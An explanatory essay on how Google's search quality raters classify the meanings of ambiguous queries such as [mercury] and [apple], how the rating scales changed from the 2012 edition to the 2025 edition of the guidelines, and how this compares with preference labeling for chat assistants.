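# Dominant, Common and Minor Interpretations: How Google's Search Raters Weigh Ambiguous Queries, and What This Offers for Labeling Chat Answers

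## What do search quality raters do, and why must they guess what a query means?

Search quality raters are paid by outside companies to judge the results of Google's search engine. Their scores help Google measure how well the engine works and decide which changes to make. Raters have a public 182-page manual, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), better known as the Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines. Part of it deals with ambiguous queries, where the words fit several meanings and the searcher has not said which one they want.

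### A rating task

A rater might get a task with the query [mercury], the label "English (US)" and a single search result, such as a page about the planet. The rater has to score how well that result serves people who enter the query, but nobody tells the rater who entered it or why. The task would look the same whether the query came from a child doing homework on the solar system or a driver insured by a company called Mercury. Google lists five meanings of [mercury] for American users (the planet, the chemical element, the insurance company, a maker of boat engines and a British aircraft from the Second World War) and adds that there are others.

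Google gives some ordinary words specific meanings here. A query is anything a person types, speaks or otherwise enters into a search engine, including images, and it is written in square brackets to resemble a search box. An interpretation is a possible meaning of the query, such as the planet or the element for [mercury]. An intent is what the user wants to accomplish under a given interpretation, and it can vary even when the meaning does not. For example, nearly everyone who types [walmart] means the retail chain, but some want directions to a nearby shop and others want to buy from the website. The locale is the language and region of the users whom the rater must represent. Some tasks also include a map showing the user's location. A result is the block on the results page together with the page it links to. For an ordinary web link, the rater must click through and judge the linked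 page. If the block carries its own content, such as a weather forecast, that content always weighs heavily in the rating.

A rater who does not understand a query is supposed to look it up. Some tasks come with a research link, and otherwise Google suggests a web search, a dictionary or an encyclopedia. Google warns raters not to rely on the top search results, because its own results pages may not show every meaning of a query. If research doesn't help, the rater can release the task, which means returning it unrated. Google's examples of queries that may call for this include [python pandas index like matrix], which few people other than some programmers would understand.

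Raters can research a query's possible meanings, but they can't find out which one a particular user had in mind, and Google doesn't really ask them to. They must represent the people of their locale and set aside their own opinions and preferences. For [mercury], this means estimating how many of the Americans who enter the query mean the planet, how many mean the metal, and so on down to meanings that almost nobody intends. The manual's classes, from "dominant" to "no chance," are rough estimates of these shares, so a rater can classify a meaning correctly even if a particular user meant something else. The rating is still a guess, because raters have only web research and their own judgment to base it on.

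Google has plenty of data on what real users click, but it still pays people to guess what a query means. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president who worked on search quality, explained why under oath in October 2023, in testimony recorded in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023). Nayak testified that clicks are misleading because people click on lurid headlines that lead to poor pages. When Google makes marginal improvements in page quality, its experiments on live traffic tend to come out slightly worse. Rare queries bring in few clicks or none, and a page can collect clicks only after Google has decided to show it. As a Google witness, Nayak had strong reason to play down the value of user data, because the government's case was partly that this data gave Google an unfair lead. His point about lurid headlines seems sound regardless,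 but it is harder to take his word on the relative importance of raters and clicks.

### The raters and their manual

In November 2023 Google reported having about 16,000 raters. Its short overview, *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), lists roughly 7,000 in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in Asia and the Pacific, and 1,000 in Latin America. Together, raters speak more than 80 languages. They must know the language and region they rate for and pass a test on the guidelines before they start. Many tasks also have their own instructions, which raters must follow along with the guidelines.

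Raters use two main scales. Page Quality, which runs from Lowest to Highest, measures how well a page achieves its purpose, taking into account the effort behind the content, the site's reputation and whether the page could do harm. The task gives raters a web address and a grid for notes but no query, so they don't have to interpret an ambiguous one like [mercury]. Needs Met, which runs from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets, measures how well a result serves the people who entered a particular query, so raters must decide what those people might have meant before they can give a score. One of Google's examples is the query [batman] from a user in Anaheim, California. A page about the Turkish city of Batman fails, however good it is, because almost nobody in Anaheim is looking for the city.

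Google first published its full guidelines for search raters on November 19, 2015, after rewriting them for mobile phones. Rijo's *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026) reports that copies had leaked in 2008, 2011 and 2012, and that in 2013 Google released a 43-page abridgment of the 161-page text raters were using. Google's announcement of the full release, *Updating Our Search Quality Rating Guidelines* (2015), says that "the guidelines reflect what Google thinks search users want" and warns that the public copy would not follow every change. The edition of January 23, 2025 matters most for ambiguous queries because its change log, reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025), lists expanded guidance on minor interpretations. The edition of September 11, 2025 was still current in October 2026. Google described it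 as a minor update that left the guidance to raters as it was, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*.

### What happens to a rating

Google pools raters' scores because a single score is of little use. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that raters score pairs of queries and results, and that Google combines the scores for each query, then combines those results across a sample of queries meant to represent everything people search for. This produces a number from 0 to 100 called information satisfaction, or IS, which reflects both relevance and reliability. Nayak called it probably the most important measure of search quality. One point is a large difference, since by his estimate removing all of Wikipedia from Google's index would lower IS by about half a point.

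Nayak described Google experiments in which use of the search engine changed roughly linearly with the IS score over the range tested, although Google's lawyers redacted the size of the effect. This is decent evidence that the pooled score tracks something people care about, but much weaker evidence that it does so for any one kind of query, because raters could misjudge ambiguous words fairly often without noticeably changing the average.

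The score also depends on how Google sets up the rating. Nayak put Google's lead over Microsoft's Bing at three to four points of IS at various times. The U.S. Department of Justice (2023) objected in trial slides that this comparison understates Bing. The slides quote Google's expert witness, Edward Fox, who testified that Google had decided some years earlier to run all its rater experiments on mobile presentations. They also quote an August 2020 document that describes the two engines as comparable on desktop.

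Besides tracking quality over time, ratings help Google choose between versions of its search engine. In a side-by-side experiment, a rater sees two sets of results for the same query, one with a proposed change and one without, and tells Google which is better and why. Google (2008) already described evaluators comparing whole result sets in this way, but the scale has since grown. Google's *Improving Search with rigorous testing* lists 124,942 side-by-side experiments in 2023, along with 719,326 search quality tests and 16,871 experiments on live traffic. Engineers and analysts review the data before they approve a change, and 4,781 changes launched that year, or about one for every 26 side-by-sides. An earlier version of the same page listed 18,015 side-by-sides and 1,653 launches in a year, according to Search Engine Land's *Google launched more than 1,600 new changes in search last year*.

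Raters' scores don't move a particular page up or down in the search results. Google tells raters this at the start of the manual, explaining that people could never rate every page on the open web. It adds that ratings also improve search engines "by providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results." That could mean that Google trains its ranking systems on the ratings, or it could mean very little.

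Court records show that Google trains ranking models on raters' scores. In *United States v. Google*, the Justice Department and a group of states sued the company for unlawfully keeping a monopoly in search, and Judge Amit Mehta ruled against Google. In the September 2, 2025 remedies opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Mehta described a ranking model called RankEmbed and its later version, RankEmbedBERT. Both rely mainly on human raters' scores and a portion, its size redacted, of 70 days of search logs. Nayak had said much the same in 2023, and had named two earlier models, RankBrain and DeepRank, that also learned from both logs and IS scores. The practice seems to extend beyond these models. According to Justice Department notes on one Google engineer's account, most of the signals used in ranking come from fitting a formula to data such as page content, clicks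 and raters' labels.

RankEmbed represents queries and documents as points in a mathematical space, and is trained to place them so that a document close to a query is likely to be relevant to it. When given a new query, the system retrieves nearby documents. Nayak testified that this helped most with rare queries, where clicks are scarce. Google weighs RankEmbed's output against many other signals when ranking pages.

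A rater who gives the planet page a high score for [mercury] doesn't directly change that page's position. But the score may help train a model to recognize good matches, which is then applied to queries and pages that no rater has seen. If thousands of raters follow the same convention about ambiguous words, that convention could plausibly affect the ranking. It is hard to say how strongly, because the court record leaves open how much the scores count relative to the logs. Google's competitors won't be able to find out from the data either, because although Mehta ordered Google to share the click and query data behind RankEmbed, the plaintiffs conceded that it could keep the raters' scores.

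### Raters of chat answers

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also learn from human judgments. A developer first trains a language model on large amounts of text, mostly from the web, and then trains it further on particular tasks such as answering questions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes these stages as pre-training and post-training. In one common post-training method, the model produces two answers to the same prompt and a person records which one is better. This record is called a preference label. The developer uses many such labels to train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read, and the developer uses those scores to train the assistant to produce answers that score well.

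Some preference labels come from the users who wrote the prompts, and some come from other AI models, but very often they come from paid workers reading someone else's request. These workers are in much the same position as search raters. Both have to supply a meaning that the request leaves open, and in both cases a model learns from their judgments and applies what it learned to requests they never saw. Suppose the prompt is "Tell me about Mercury," and one answer describes the planet while the other describes the metal. The preference label is the same whether a rater chose the planet because that answer is better written, because most people who ask probably want the planet, or because the metal never came to mind.

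## How do the guidelines sort a query's meanings by likelihood?

Google sorts a query's meanings into five classes by how many users are likely to have each meaning in mind. The table is based on the definitions in the January 23, 2025 edition of the guidelines. Google kept the same wording in September.

| Class | Users who have the meaning in mind | Example for English-speaking users in the US |
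|---|---|---|
| Dominant | Most | The computer company for [apple] |
| Common | Many or some | The planet for [mercury] |
| Reasonable minor | Fewer, but the meaning is still worth including in a set of results | The insurance company for [mercury] |
| Unlikely minor | Very few | The British aircraft for [mercury] |
| No chance | Almost none | An overheated pet for [hot dog] |

A query doesn't need a meaning in every class. For [apple], the computer company is dominant, the fruit and a person's name are common, and a city is an unlikely minor meaning. The query [mercury] has no dominant meaning. The planet and the chemical element are both common, and Google lists the minor meanings in order from the insurance company, which is reasonable, through the maker of boat engines to the British aircraft, which is unlikely. The query [ada] has no dominant meaning either, because it has three common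 ones: the Americans with Disabilities Act, the American Dental Association and the American Diabetes Association.

The [apple] example shows that a query can have both a dominant meaning and common ones. This was unclear in the June 2012 edition, where Google introduced common meanings with the remark that some queries have no dominant one, and used [mercury] to illustrate them. A rater could easily have concluded that a query has either one dominant meaning or several common ones.

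The guidelines don't give a percentage for any of the classes. "Most" normally means more than half, so if each user means one thing, a query can have at most one dominant meaning. The line between common and minor meanings is vague. "Many or some" users have a common meaning in mind and fewer have a minor one, but Google doesn't say how many fewer. If two raters agree that a tenth of the Americans who enter [mercury] want the insurance company, one could still call that meaning common and the other minor without either misreading the definitions.

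A single class can also cover a wide range, since a dominant meaning might be what 55% of users intend or what 99% do. Google says the website is "by far" the dominant meaning of [amazon], but the class name doesn't convey the "by far." Still, percentages might not help much, because raters have no figures to check them against.

Whether a minor meaning is reasonable or unlikely depends on its usefulness in the results as well as its frequency. Google says a reasonable one helps fewer users but is still useful in a set of results, "because different users may want different things." An unlikely one is possible in theory, but very few users are likely to have it in mind. A rater classifying the insurance company as a meaning of [mercury] therefore has to consider both how many people want it and whether including it would improve the results.

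In 2012, Google's guidelines had a single class of minor meanings, those that few users have in mind. For the query [mercury], the examples were Mercury Marine Insurance and the San Jose Mercury News. Google probably separated unlikely meanings from other minor ones in the expanded guidance of January 2025. The split affects ratings because a page about an unlikely meaning can't score well, however good it is.

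A meaning can fit a query's words perfectly and still rank at the bottom of the scale, as a no-chance meaning. "Hot dog" can describe an overheated pet, but almost no American who enters [hot dog] wants to read about one. An obscure 1984 film called *Hot Dog* ranks slightly higher, as an unlikely minor meaning, because a few people may be looking for it. The border between these two classes isn't always clear. Google calls the Turkish city of Batman only "potentially" a no-chance meaning of [batman] for a user in California.

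### How raters estimate the shares

Google expects the dominant meaning, if there is one, to be clear to a rater, "especially after doing a little web research." Research is much better for finding a query's meanings than for finding out how many people want each one. A rater can quickly learn from an encyclopedia that Mercury is a planet, a metal and an aircraft, but the encyclopedia may give an aircraft that almost nobody searches for as much space as the planet. Raters have to rely mainly on what they know about the people of their locale to judge how many want each meaning.

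Google warns raters not to rely on the top results when they estimate which meanings are likely. A rater who entered [mercury] into Google and counted the meanings on the first page would miss some. The method would also be circular. If the search engine wrongly favored the planet, raters would conclude that most people want the planet and then give the engine good scores for its mistake. The warning was a little weaker in 2012, when Google told raters not to rely "only" on the ranking of results. Under either version, raters can still use Google to discover meanings they hadn't thought of, which seems sensible.

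A rater who knows of only one meaning for a query can still misjudge how likely that meaning is, as people's names show. Google cautions that several people share the unusual name [sam wen], which may seem to refer to only one person, and that it isn't clear that most users want any particular one of them. According to Google, many or most queries for people's names have no dominant meaning, so a rater who finds one Sam Wen should keep looking for others.

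### How place and time change the classes

The same query can mean different things in different countries. In Google's 2012 example, [football] means American football to users in the United States and soccer to users in the United Kingdom. The rater can tell which sport is meant from the task's locale alone.

Sometimes a rater also needs to know the user's city. In Austin, Texas, [verbena] could refer to a plant or to a popular restaurant called Verbena. In Flint, Michigan, it refers only to the plant, because the restaurant isn't well known outside Austin. Both queries are labeled "English (US)," so a rater who knows the United States well could still miss the restaurant without looking up what [verbena] could mean in Austin.

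Google suggests that raters ask whether people in different cities or countries would be looking for different things. For many or most queries, such as [distance between the earth and the moon], the user's location within the locale makes no difference. If the query names a place, that place takes priority over the user's location. For example, a user in Dallas who enters [New York hotels] wants a hotel in New York.

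Meanings also shift over time. In 2007, people who entered [iphone] were looking for the first iPhone, and in 2022 they were looking for the iPhone 13. Google expects the dominant meaning to change again as new models come out. [George Bush] meant the 41st president to a user in 1994 and his son, the 43rd, to a user in 2004. Unless the query specifies otherwise, raters should assume that people want current information, the latest model of a product or the most recent occurrence of a regular event. Ratings therefore go out of date. Even an accurate 2007 score for a page about the first iPhone would be a poor guide to what people wanted in 2022.

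In 2012, Google listed the Mercury car brand as a common meaning of [mercury], alongside the planet and the element. By 2025, the brand was no longer in the example. Ford stopped making Mercury cars in 2011, so fewer people presumably search for them each year. But Google notes that its 2025 table shows only a few of the query's many meanings, so raters can't infer the brand's current class from its absence.

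### One meaning, several intents

Like [walmart], the query [harvard] has one obvious meaning but several intents. A user may want the official website, directions to the campus, information about applying, the school's history, recent news or updates on sporting events. Users can also have the same intent but different meanings in mind. Two people who enter [mercury] may both want a general introduction, one to the planet and the other to the metal.

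Google groups intents into four broad types: Know, where the user wants information; Do, where the user wants to accomplish something, such as paying a parking ticket; Website, where the user wants a particular site or page; and Visit-in-Person, where the user wants somewhere to go. A Know query is called Know Simple if it has a short answer that most people would agree on. For example, [barack obama height] is Know Simple, while [barack obama] is a broad Know query, because some users may want a biography and others his books or social media posts. Google tells raters not to worry about separating Know from Do too strictly, since many queries fit both.

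Likelihood matters for intents as well as interpretations. Google considers it fairly unlikely that someone who enters [walmart] wants a news article about the company's charitable donations from 2001. Likewise, few people who enter [harvard] are looking for one particular course, such as "The Science and Psychology of Music." In both cases the unlikely intent is much narrower than the query. Someone who wanted that course would probably have typed more than the university's name.

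The shares work differently for intents, however. A person who enters [mercury] usually means only one of the things called Mercury, so the shares of its meanings should add up to about 100%. But Google points out that one user can have many intents for one query. Someone thinking of applying to Harvard may want to read about admissions and also find out how to get to the campus. If that is typical, the shares of the intents add up to more than 100%, and a rater shouldn't assume that one popular intent makes the others less common.

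Interpretation and intent can be hard to tell apart. Google treats the first iPhone and the iPhone 13 as different interpretations of [iphone], but one could equally say that everyone means the iPhone and most people want to know about the latest one. The choice makes little difference to the rating, because the scale treats interpretation and intent alike. Raters need the distinction mainly as a reminder to consider what the user wants after working out what the words refer to.

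### When the wording rules a meaning out

In 2012, Google asked raters to judge whether one intent of an ambiguous query was more likely than another. In the January 2025 edition, Google asks whether a particular intent is reasonable, and tells raters to lean toward saying yes, "because so many people search for so many things." This question is easier because a rater no longer has to decide whether more people want directions to Harvard or its history, as long as both are plausible. The change also protects users whose needs a rater wouldn't have thought of. The risk is that raters will accept anything loosely connected with the query.

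Google gives three examples where leaning toward yes would be a mistake. The first is [lewis county non emergency number], from a user in Centralia, Washington. The county's emergency number isn't a reasonable minor intent, even though it is a phone number for the right county, because the user explicitly asked for the non-emergency number. Google tells raters to pay attention to important words and notes that people can become frustrated when results ignore them.

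In the second example, [is egg salad healthy], the user wants information such as calories, fat and the healthfulness of eggs. A recipe with no nutritional information isn't a reasonable result. Google concedes that people may be interested in recipes as a next step, but they asked about health, not cooking. This is the most debatable of the three examples, because many people who enter the query might be glad to see a recipe. A rater who only estimated how many people would like the page could therefore get the wrong answer.

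The third example is [can bears climb mountains]. A page about mountain climbing in Bears Ears, a national monument in Utah, contains several of the same words, but only by coincidence, much as in the example of the overheated pet. The page has nothing to do with whether bears can climb.

The instruction to be generous and the three exceptions are compatible if raters apply them to different kinds of query. A single word such as [harvard] gives little indication of what the user wants, so a rater has little reason to exclude an ordinary interest in the university. The longer queries specify what the user wants, so a rater should expect the results to match. Many queries fall between these extremes, and Google offers no general test for when a request is specific enough to rule out a related need, so raters have to work that out from the examples.

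### Whose meaning counts

In 2012 Google titled its rule about perspective "Raters Must Represent the User" and defined the user as someone who lives in the task location, reads the task language and has typed the query. By the edition of December 5, 2019, Google had changed the heading to "Raters Must Represent People in their Rating Locale," which it still uses. The task probably didn't change much, since the 2012 classes already depended on how many users had a meaning in mind. But the plural is clearer, because a rater who pictures "the user" of [mercury] may imagine one typical person who wants the planet and give too little thought to users who mean something else.

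The older definition was better in one respect, because it specified that the user had typed the query. The people who matter are those in the locale who enter these words, and they can differ a lot from the general population. Few Americans know that pandas is a tool for programmers, but most of those who enter [python pandas index like matrix] surely do.

The same problem can affect familiar words. In 2012 Google described the minor meanings of [mercury] as ones that most American users probably didn't know about. That is some evidence that few people search for them, but a well-known meaning isn't always one that people search for often. Almost every American has heard of the planet Mercury, yet most can go years without needing to look it up. Far fewer have a policy with the insurance company Mercury, but those customers have a reason to search for it whenever they need to pay a bill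 or make a claim. A rater who considers only how well known each meaning is will tend to overestimate the planet's share of searches.

Raters must also keep their own circumstances out of the estimate. A rater insured with Mercury shouldn't count the insurer as a common meaning for that reason, and an astronomer shouldn't dismiss it. Even if a rater learned that the searcher in one [mercury] task was a driver looking for the insurer's phone number, the insurance company would still be a minor meaning, because one driver barely changes the share of Americans who want it.

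## How does the likelihood of a meaning affect the rating?

After a rater sorts the meanings of [mercury] into classes, the class of each meaning limits how high a page about it can score. In 2012, the limit dropped with each less likely class, so even an excellent page about a rare meaning got a middling rating. Google has since moved to something closer to a single threshold. A page about any meaning likely enough to count as reasonable can now get a high rating, depending on how well it helps the people who have that meaning in mind.

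### The 2012 ladder

In June 2012, raters chose from five ratings: Vital, Useful, Relevant, Slightly Relevant, and Off-Topic or Useless. They used a sixth, Unratable, for pages that did not load or were in a foreign language. Google set the highest rating a page could get for each class of meaning.

| Class of meaning | Highest rating in 2012 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant | Vital | The Microsoft operating system for [windows] |
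| Common | Useful | The glass kind for [windows] |
| Minor | Relevant | The record label for [mercury] |
| No chance | Off-Topic or Useless | A pig from New Guinea for [guinea pig] |

A poor page could always score below the maximum for its class. Within the minor class, Google also told raters to give lower ratings to meanings they thought less likely. A page about the 1984 film *Hot Dog*, a minor meaning, could have been rated as high as Relevant, but Google rated it only Slightly Relevant in its example because it wouldn't help most users. For the query [guinea pig], pigs in New Guinea were a no-chance meaning. Google conceded that New Guinea probably does have pigs, but even a superb page about them would have been rated Off-Topic or Useless.

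A query could already have both a dominant and a common meaning in 2012, as the two [windows] examples show. Google confirmed this in a note.

The top rating, Vital, required a dominant meaning, and the page also had to be the official one or the exact page the user was trying to reach. Most people who enter [guinea pig] mean the pet, but no page could be Vital for that query because nobody owns the topic of guinea pigs. The rating also didn't depend on helpfulness, and Google noted that some Vital pages were official without being very helpful.

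Google treated intents in much the same way. Someone who enters [tetris] most likely wants to play the game, so a page where they could do that could get any rating, while a page on the history of Tetris could get Relevant at most. Google explained that "ratings should reflect how many users these pages would help."

The rating definitions followed the same principle, depending largely on what share of users a page would help. A Useful page was very helpful for most users, and a Relevant page was helpful for many or some. A Slightly Relevant page was helpful for some or few, and an Off-Topic or Useless page was helpful for very few or none.

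But these definitions didn't quite fit the ladder. For example, the query [ada] has no dominant meaning. An excellent page from the American Dental Association can't be very helpful for most users who type it, because most of them don't mean the association, so by the definitions the page was Relevant. On the ladder, however, a page about a common meaning could reach Useful, and Google told raters not to lower such pages. Two careful raters following the same manual could have given the page different scores. Google advised raters who were torn between two ratings to use the lower one, but here that would have gone against its own rule about common meanings.

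### The current scale

The Needs Met scale also has five main ratings. The table gives their definitions from the January 2025 edition, which apply to intents as well as meanings.

| Rating | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Fully Meets | The one specific result that a clear query asks for |
| Highly Meets | A very helpful result for any dominant, common or reasonable minor meaning |
| Moderately Meets | A helpful result for any of those meanings |
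| Slightly Meets | A less helpful result for any of those meanings, or a helpful result for an unlikely minor one |
| Fails to Meet | A result that helps nobody or almost nobody, such as one about a no-chance meaning |

Fully Meets is harder to get than Vital was. All or almost all users must want the same specific thing and be completely satisfied with the result. The Amazon website qualifies for [amazon], even though the word has other meanings, but no result can qualify for [ada]. Even a query with only one meaning may have no Fully Meets result if users want different things. In Jacksonville, Florida, some users who enter [target] want a nearby shop and others want the retailer's website, so neither the list of shops nor the website can get Fully Meets.

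Google's celebrity examples show that being official no longer earns a page the top rating. In 2012, Madonna's official website got the top rating, Vital, for [madonna]. In 2025, Celine Dion's official website gets Highly Meets for [celine dion], because people who enter her name want too many different things for one page to satisfy them all. Google rates the actress Kristen Wiig's official site only Moderately Meets because it has little content and nobody has updated it in years, while a fan site with more than 50,000 pictures of her gets Highly Meets.

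For most queries, Highly Meets is the highest rating available, and many results can deserve it. Whether a result drops to Moderately Meets depends on how satisfying it is, not on how many people want that kind of result. One of Google's examples is a 14-second video of a baby emperor penguin walking up to an adult, for the query [emperor penguin]. Google accepts that wanting cute penguin videos is reasonable, but rates this one Moderately Meets because it isn't very satisfying.

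A page can be rated Slightly Meets because it is outdated or because it covers an unlikely meaning of the query. A page about the 2010 Honda Odyssey gets this rating for [honda odyssey] because its information is old, even though it has the right meaning. A good page about the film *Hot Dog* gets the same rating for [hot dog] because users are unlikely to mean the film. Someone who saw only the ratings couldn't tell which problem each page had.

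Google's examples near the bottom of the scale are less consistent than the definitions. For [ibm], Google rates pictures of the company's logo Slightly Meets, although it describes them as not very helpful and the intent as an unlikely minor one. For [amazon], it rates directions to the company's office in Austin, Texas, Fails to Meet because, it says, very few people go there. Both intents are rare, and it isn't obvious from the definitions why one result scores higher.

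A page that matches the right meaning can still fail if it lacks the specific thing the user asked for. For [starting jets quarterback 2001], a page on a trustworthy football website fails because it doesn't name the quarterback. In 2012, Google gave a rating of Slightly Relevant to a page that described old maps of Texas without showing any, for the query [map of texas in the late 1800s]. That page would probably fail under the current rule.

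Raters now also apply the scale to AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes for some searches. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) reports that Google added examples of AI Overviews in September 2025, and that these examples seem to mirror those for older features, such as the short extracts Google shows above ordinary links.

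### One page under both editions

The homepage of the insurance company Mercury makes a good test of the two systems. Suppose it is an excellent page, and suppose that of every 1,000 Americans who enter [mercury], 100 want the insurer. (The number is invented.)

Under the 2012 edition, the insurer is a minor meaning, so its homepage can get Relevant at best, and a rater who thinks 100 in 1,000 is very few might choose Slightly Relevant. Under the 2025 edition, the insurer is a reasonable minor meaning, and the same homepage gets Highly Meets. Even the best page about the planet can't get a higher rating, because [mercury] has no dominant meaning and so no result can get Fully Meets.

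In this example, the page and the number of people who want it are the same in both years. In 2012 the rater mainly estimated how many of the 1,000 people the page would help. In 2025 the rater first decides whether the 100 people who want the page are worth serving at all, and then how well it serves them.

In 2012, an equally good page about the British aircraft was in the same class as the insurer's and had the same ceiling, though a rater would probably have put it a step lower because fewer people want it. In 2025, the aircraft is an unlikely minor meaning, so the page gets Slightly Meets, two steps below the insurer's. The change therefore helped some minor meanings but not others.

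We can compare the 2012 and current systems by treating every rating as the lower of two numbers, the rating the page would deserve for helpfulness alone and a maximum that depends on the class of meaning. In 2012 the maximum fell one step with each class, and it fell further within the minor class. Now, leaving aside Fully Meets, the maximum is the same for dominant, common and reasonable minor meanings. It is two steps lower for unlikely meanings and three steps lower for no-chance meanings.

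Likelihood no longer changes the rating among reasonable meanings, so many mistakes about it are harmless. A rater who wrongly thinks the insurer is a common meaning of [mercury] will still give its homepage the right score, whereas in 2012 the same mistake could have raised the score by a step. But a rater who wrongly thinks the insurer is an unlikely meaning will now score its homepage two steps too low. The line between reasonable and unlikely meanings is vague, and it affects scores much more than any line in the old system did.

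Google deals with this partly by telling raters to lean toward calling a meaning reasonable, whereas in 2012 it told them to choose the lower rating when in doubt. A page about a doubtful meaning therefore has a better chance of a favorable rating than it did then, and when raters misjudge a rare meaning, they are more likely to be too generous than too harsh. That seems better for a search engine, which can show results about the insurer a few places below those about the planet and still serve people looking for the planet.

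A single rating now carries less information. If the insurer's homepage and the best planet page both get Highly Meets, the scores don't show that the planet page should come first, although more people want it. Google presumably learns which meaning is more popular from other evidence, such as what people click.

Two map examples show the same shift for intents. In 2012 Google rated a map of Seoul Relevant for [seoul, korea] because it would help many or some users. In 2025 Google rates a map of Seattle Highly Meets for [seattle, washington] because it is very helpful for a reasonable intent. The comparison is imperfect because the Seattle map, which opens into a more detailed one, may simply be a better result. But Google mentions how many users the map would help only when explaining the Seoul rating.

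In the current edition, ratings still sometimes depend on how many users a result would help. An article about falling leaves as a cause of allergies gets Slightly Meets for [allergy symptoms], partly because few people would find something so specific very helpful. Google also gives Highly Meets to the restaurant Verbena for a user in Austin, noting that most such users probably need the restaurant, although the current definitions only require it to be a reasonable meaning.

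### When the rule changed

By May 2019 Google had replaced the old rating names with the Needs Met scale, but raters still had to consider both how likely a meaning was and how helpful the result was. A very helpful result for a dominant meaning got Highly Meets, or in some cases Fully Meets. For a common meaning it got Highly Meets or Moderately Meets, depending on how likely the meaning was. For a "very minor" meaning it got Slightly Meets or lower, because few users might be interested in that meaning. A result for a no-chance meaning got Fails to Meet.

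In some ways this version was stricter than the 2012 scale. A page about a common meaning could be rated one step lower just because the meaning wasn't common enough, which settled the old conflict over [ada] in favor of counting users. A page about a very minor meaning could get at most the fourth-highest of the five ratings, down from the third-highest in 2012. Google gave no rule for meanings between common and very minor, so the insurer's homepage is hard to place on this scale. Either Moderately Meets or Slightly Meets would have been defensible.

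The change therefore came between May 2019 and January 2025. Some of the best evidence for it is in examples that Google kept. For the query [bible passages], both editions include a web page that shows an error message but still links to every passage in the Bible. In 2019 Google wrote that the page would be very helpful for most users. In 2025 Google calls it a very helpful result and leaves out the reference to users, which the new scale no longer needs. It made the same cut in its comment on a medical page about the symptoms of dehydration.

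Google's change log narrows the dates further. For November 2023 Google lists simpler definitions for the Needs Met scale, along with new guidance and examples to match. The expanded guidance on minor meanings followed in January 2025. The update in between is an unlikely candidate, because the log mentions only new material on untrustworthy pages. (Google dates that update to February 2024, while Search Engine Roundtable puts it in March and connects it with changes to Google's spam rules.)

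Google probably rewrote the definitions in November 2023 and added detail on minor meanings in January 2025. The word "expanded" in the log suggests that there was already something to expand. The 2023 definitions may already have divided minor meanings into reasonable and unlikely ones, but the log entries are too short to settle this. Fiercesite (2023), a trade account written soon after the November update, also describes the changes as mostly about user intent and Needs Met.

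Google may have taken some steps before January 2023, when the log begins. Search Engine Roundtable (2019) reported a colleague's finding that the December 2019 edition put more emphasis on diversity and impartiality and changed some of the language about users. These changes fit a move away from rating for the majority, but they are far from proof that the scale itself changed then.

The no-chance class predates the November 2023 update. It was on the scale of interpretations in 2012 and in the rules of May 2019.

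Google's public explanations for the change are general. In *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search*, Google says it updates the guidelines to keep them working as intended, and that some updates address problems it has found in Search. The guidelines contain a more specific argument. People use search for very different purposes, so a query with many meanings needs a set of results that reflects them. Google wants search engines to aim for a variety of Highly Meets results, which would be difficult if only the most popular meanings could earn that rating.

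It is reasonable to infer that this argument about diversity led Google to make the change, but Google could also have had a more practical motive. Raters can judge whether a meaning is reasonable more easily than they can estimate how many people want it, so their scores should vary less for reasons unrelated to the results. Google described the 2023 definitions as simplified, which fits this explanation at least as well as the one about diversity.

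### Where likelihood does not decide

The number of interested users doesn't settle the rating of harmful, hateful, violent or sexually explicit results. Google considers these appropriate only if the person's wording makes clear that they want such content and has no other reasonable interpretation. Ordinary content can get a high rating if it fits one reasonable meaning of the search, even if there are others.

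Google's guidance on this is most detailed for pornography, where it divides queries into three groups. The first group has a clear non-porn intent and includes [girls], [wives], [cheerleaders] and [people kissing]. A pornographic page fails for all of these, as it does for [toys], [car pictures] and [how tall is a camel], because Google considers uninvited porn a very bad experience for many users. Some people who enter [girls] are probably looking for porn, so "clear" can't mean that every user has a non-porn intent.

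Queries in the second group, such as [breast] and [sex], have both a pornographic and an innocent meaning. Raters must set aside what they believe about users and treat the innocent meaning as dominant, "even though some or many users may be looking for porn." For [breasts], a page with anatomical or health information gets Highly Meets, and a pornographic page gets Fails to Meet. If raters used the ordinary classes and thought that many users wanted porn, porn would be a common meaning, and a very helpful pornographic page could get Highly Meets.

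However, calling anatomy the dominant meaning of [breasts] isn't enough to justify the Fails to Meet rating that Google wants for pornographic pages. Under the current scale, one dominant meaning doesn't lower the ratings of the others. The computer company is the dominant meaning of [apple], for example, but an excellent page about the fruit can still get Highly Meets. A pornographic page could still score well for [breasts] unless raters treat porn as a no-chance meaning. Google already had a section on possible porn intent in 2019, when likelihood counted for more, and the word "dominant" may be left over from then.

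The third group is queries that clearly ask for porn, such as [cheerleader porn]. Raters judge a pornographic page for these queries by how helpful it is, as they would any other result. Google warns them not to give a high rating just because the page and query are both pornographic. If the user names a particular porn site, that site's homepage gets Fully Meets and a different porn site gets Fails to Meet. A page that tries to install malicious software should get a low rating even if its pictures fit the query. Raters also give every pornographic page a separate flag, whatever the query.

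The rule may be tolerable for people who do want porn because they can get it by adding a word and searching for [cheerleader porn] instead of [cheerleaders]. A child who searches for [cheerleaders] and sees porn can't undo the experience so easily. Google doesn't make this comparison, but it would justify giving the innocent meaning priority even if only a minority of searchers wanted it.

In 2019 Google had a similar rule for offensive material. When a query seemed to ask for or tolerate such material, raters had to assume that the user mainly wanted to learn about the subject. Google's examples included [are women evil] and [did the holocaust happen?]. Raters were not to assume that these users held offensive views or merely wanted them confirmed. To get Highly Meets, an informational page had to come from a highly trustworthy and accurate source and help users understand why the topic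 is offensive. Google was less strict about sources when users clearly wanted an alternative viewpoint. The January 2025 edition no longer has a separate section on these queries. Raters now rely on the general rule that hateful or harmful content fails if the user is clearly not looking for it.

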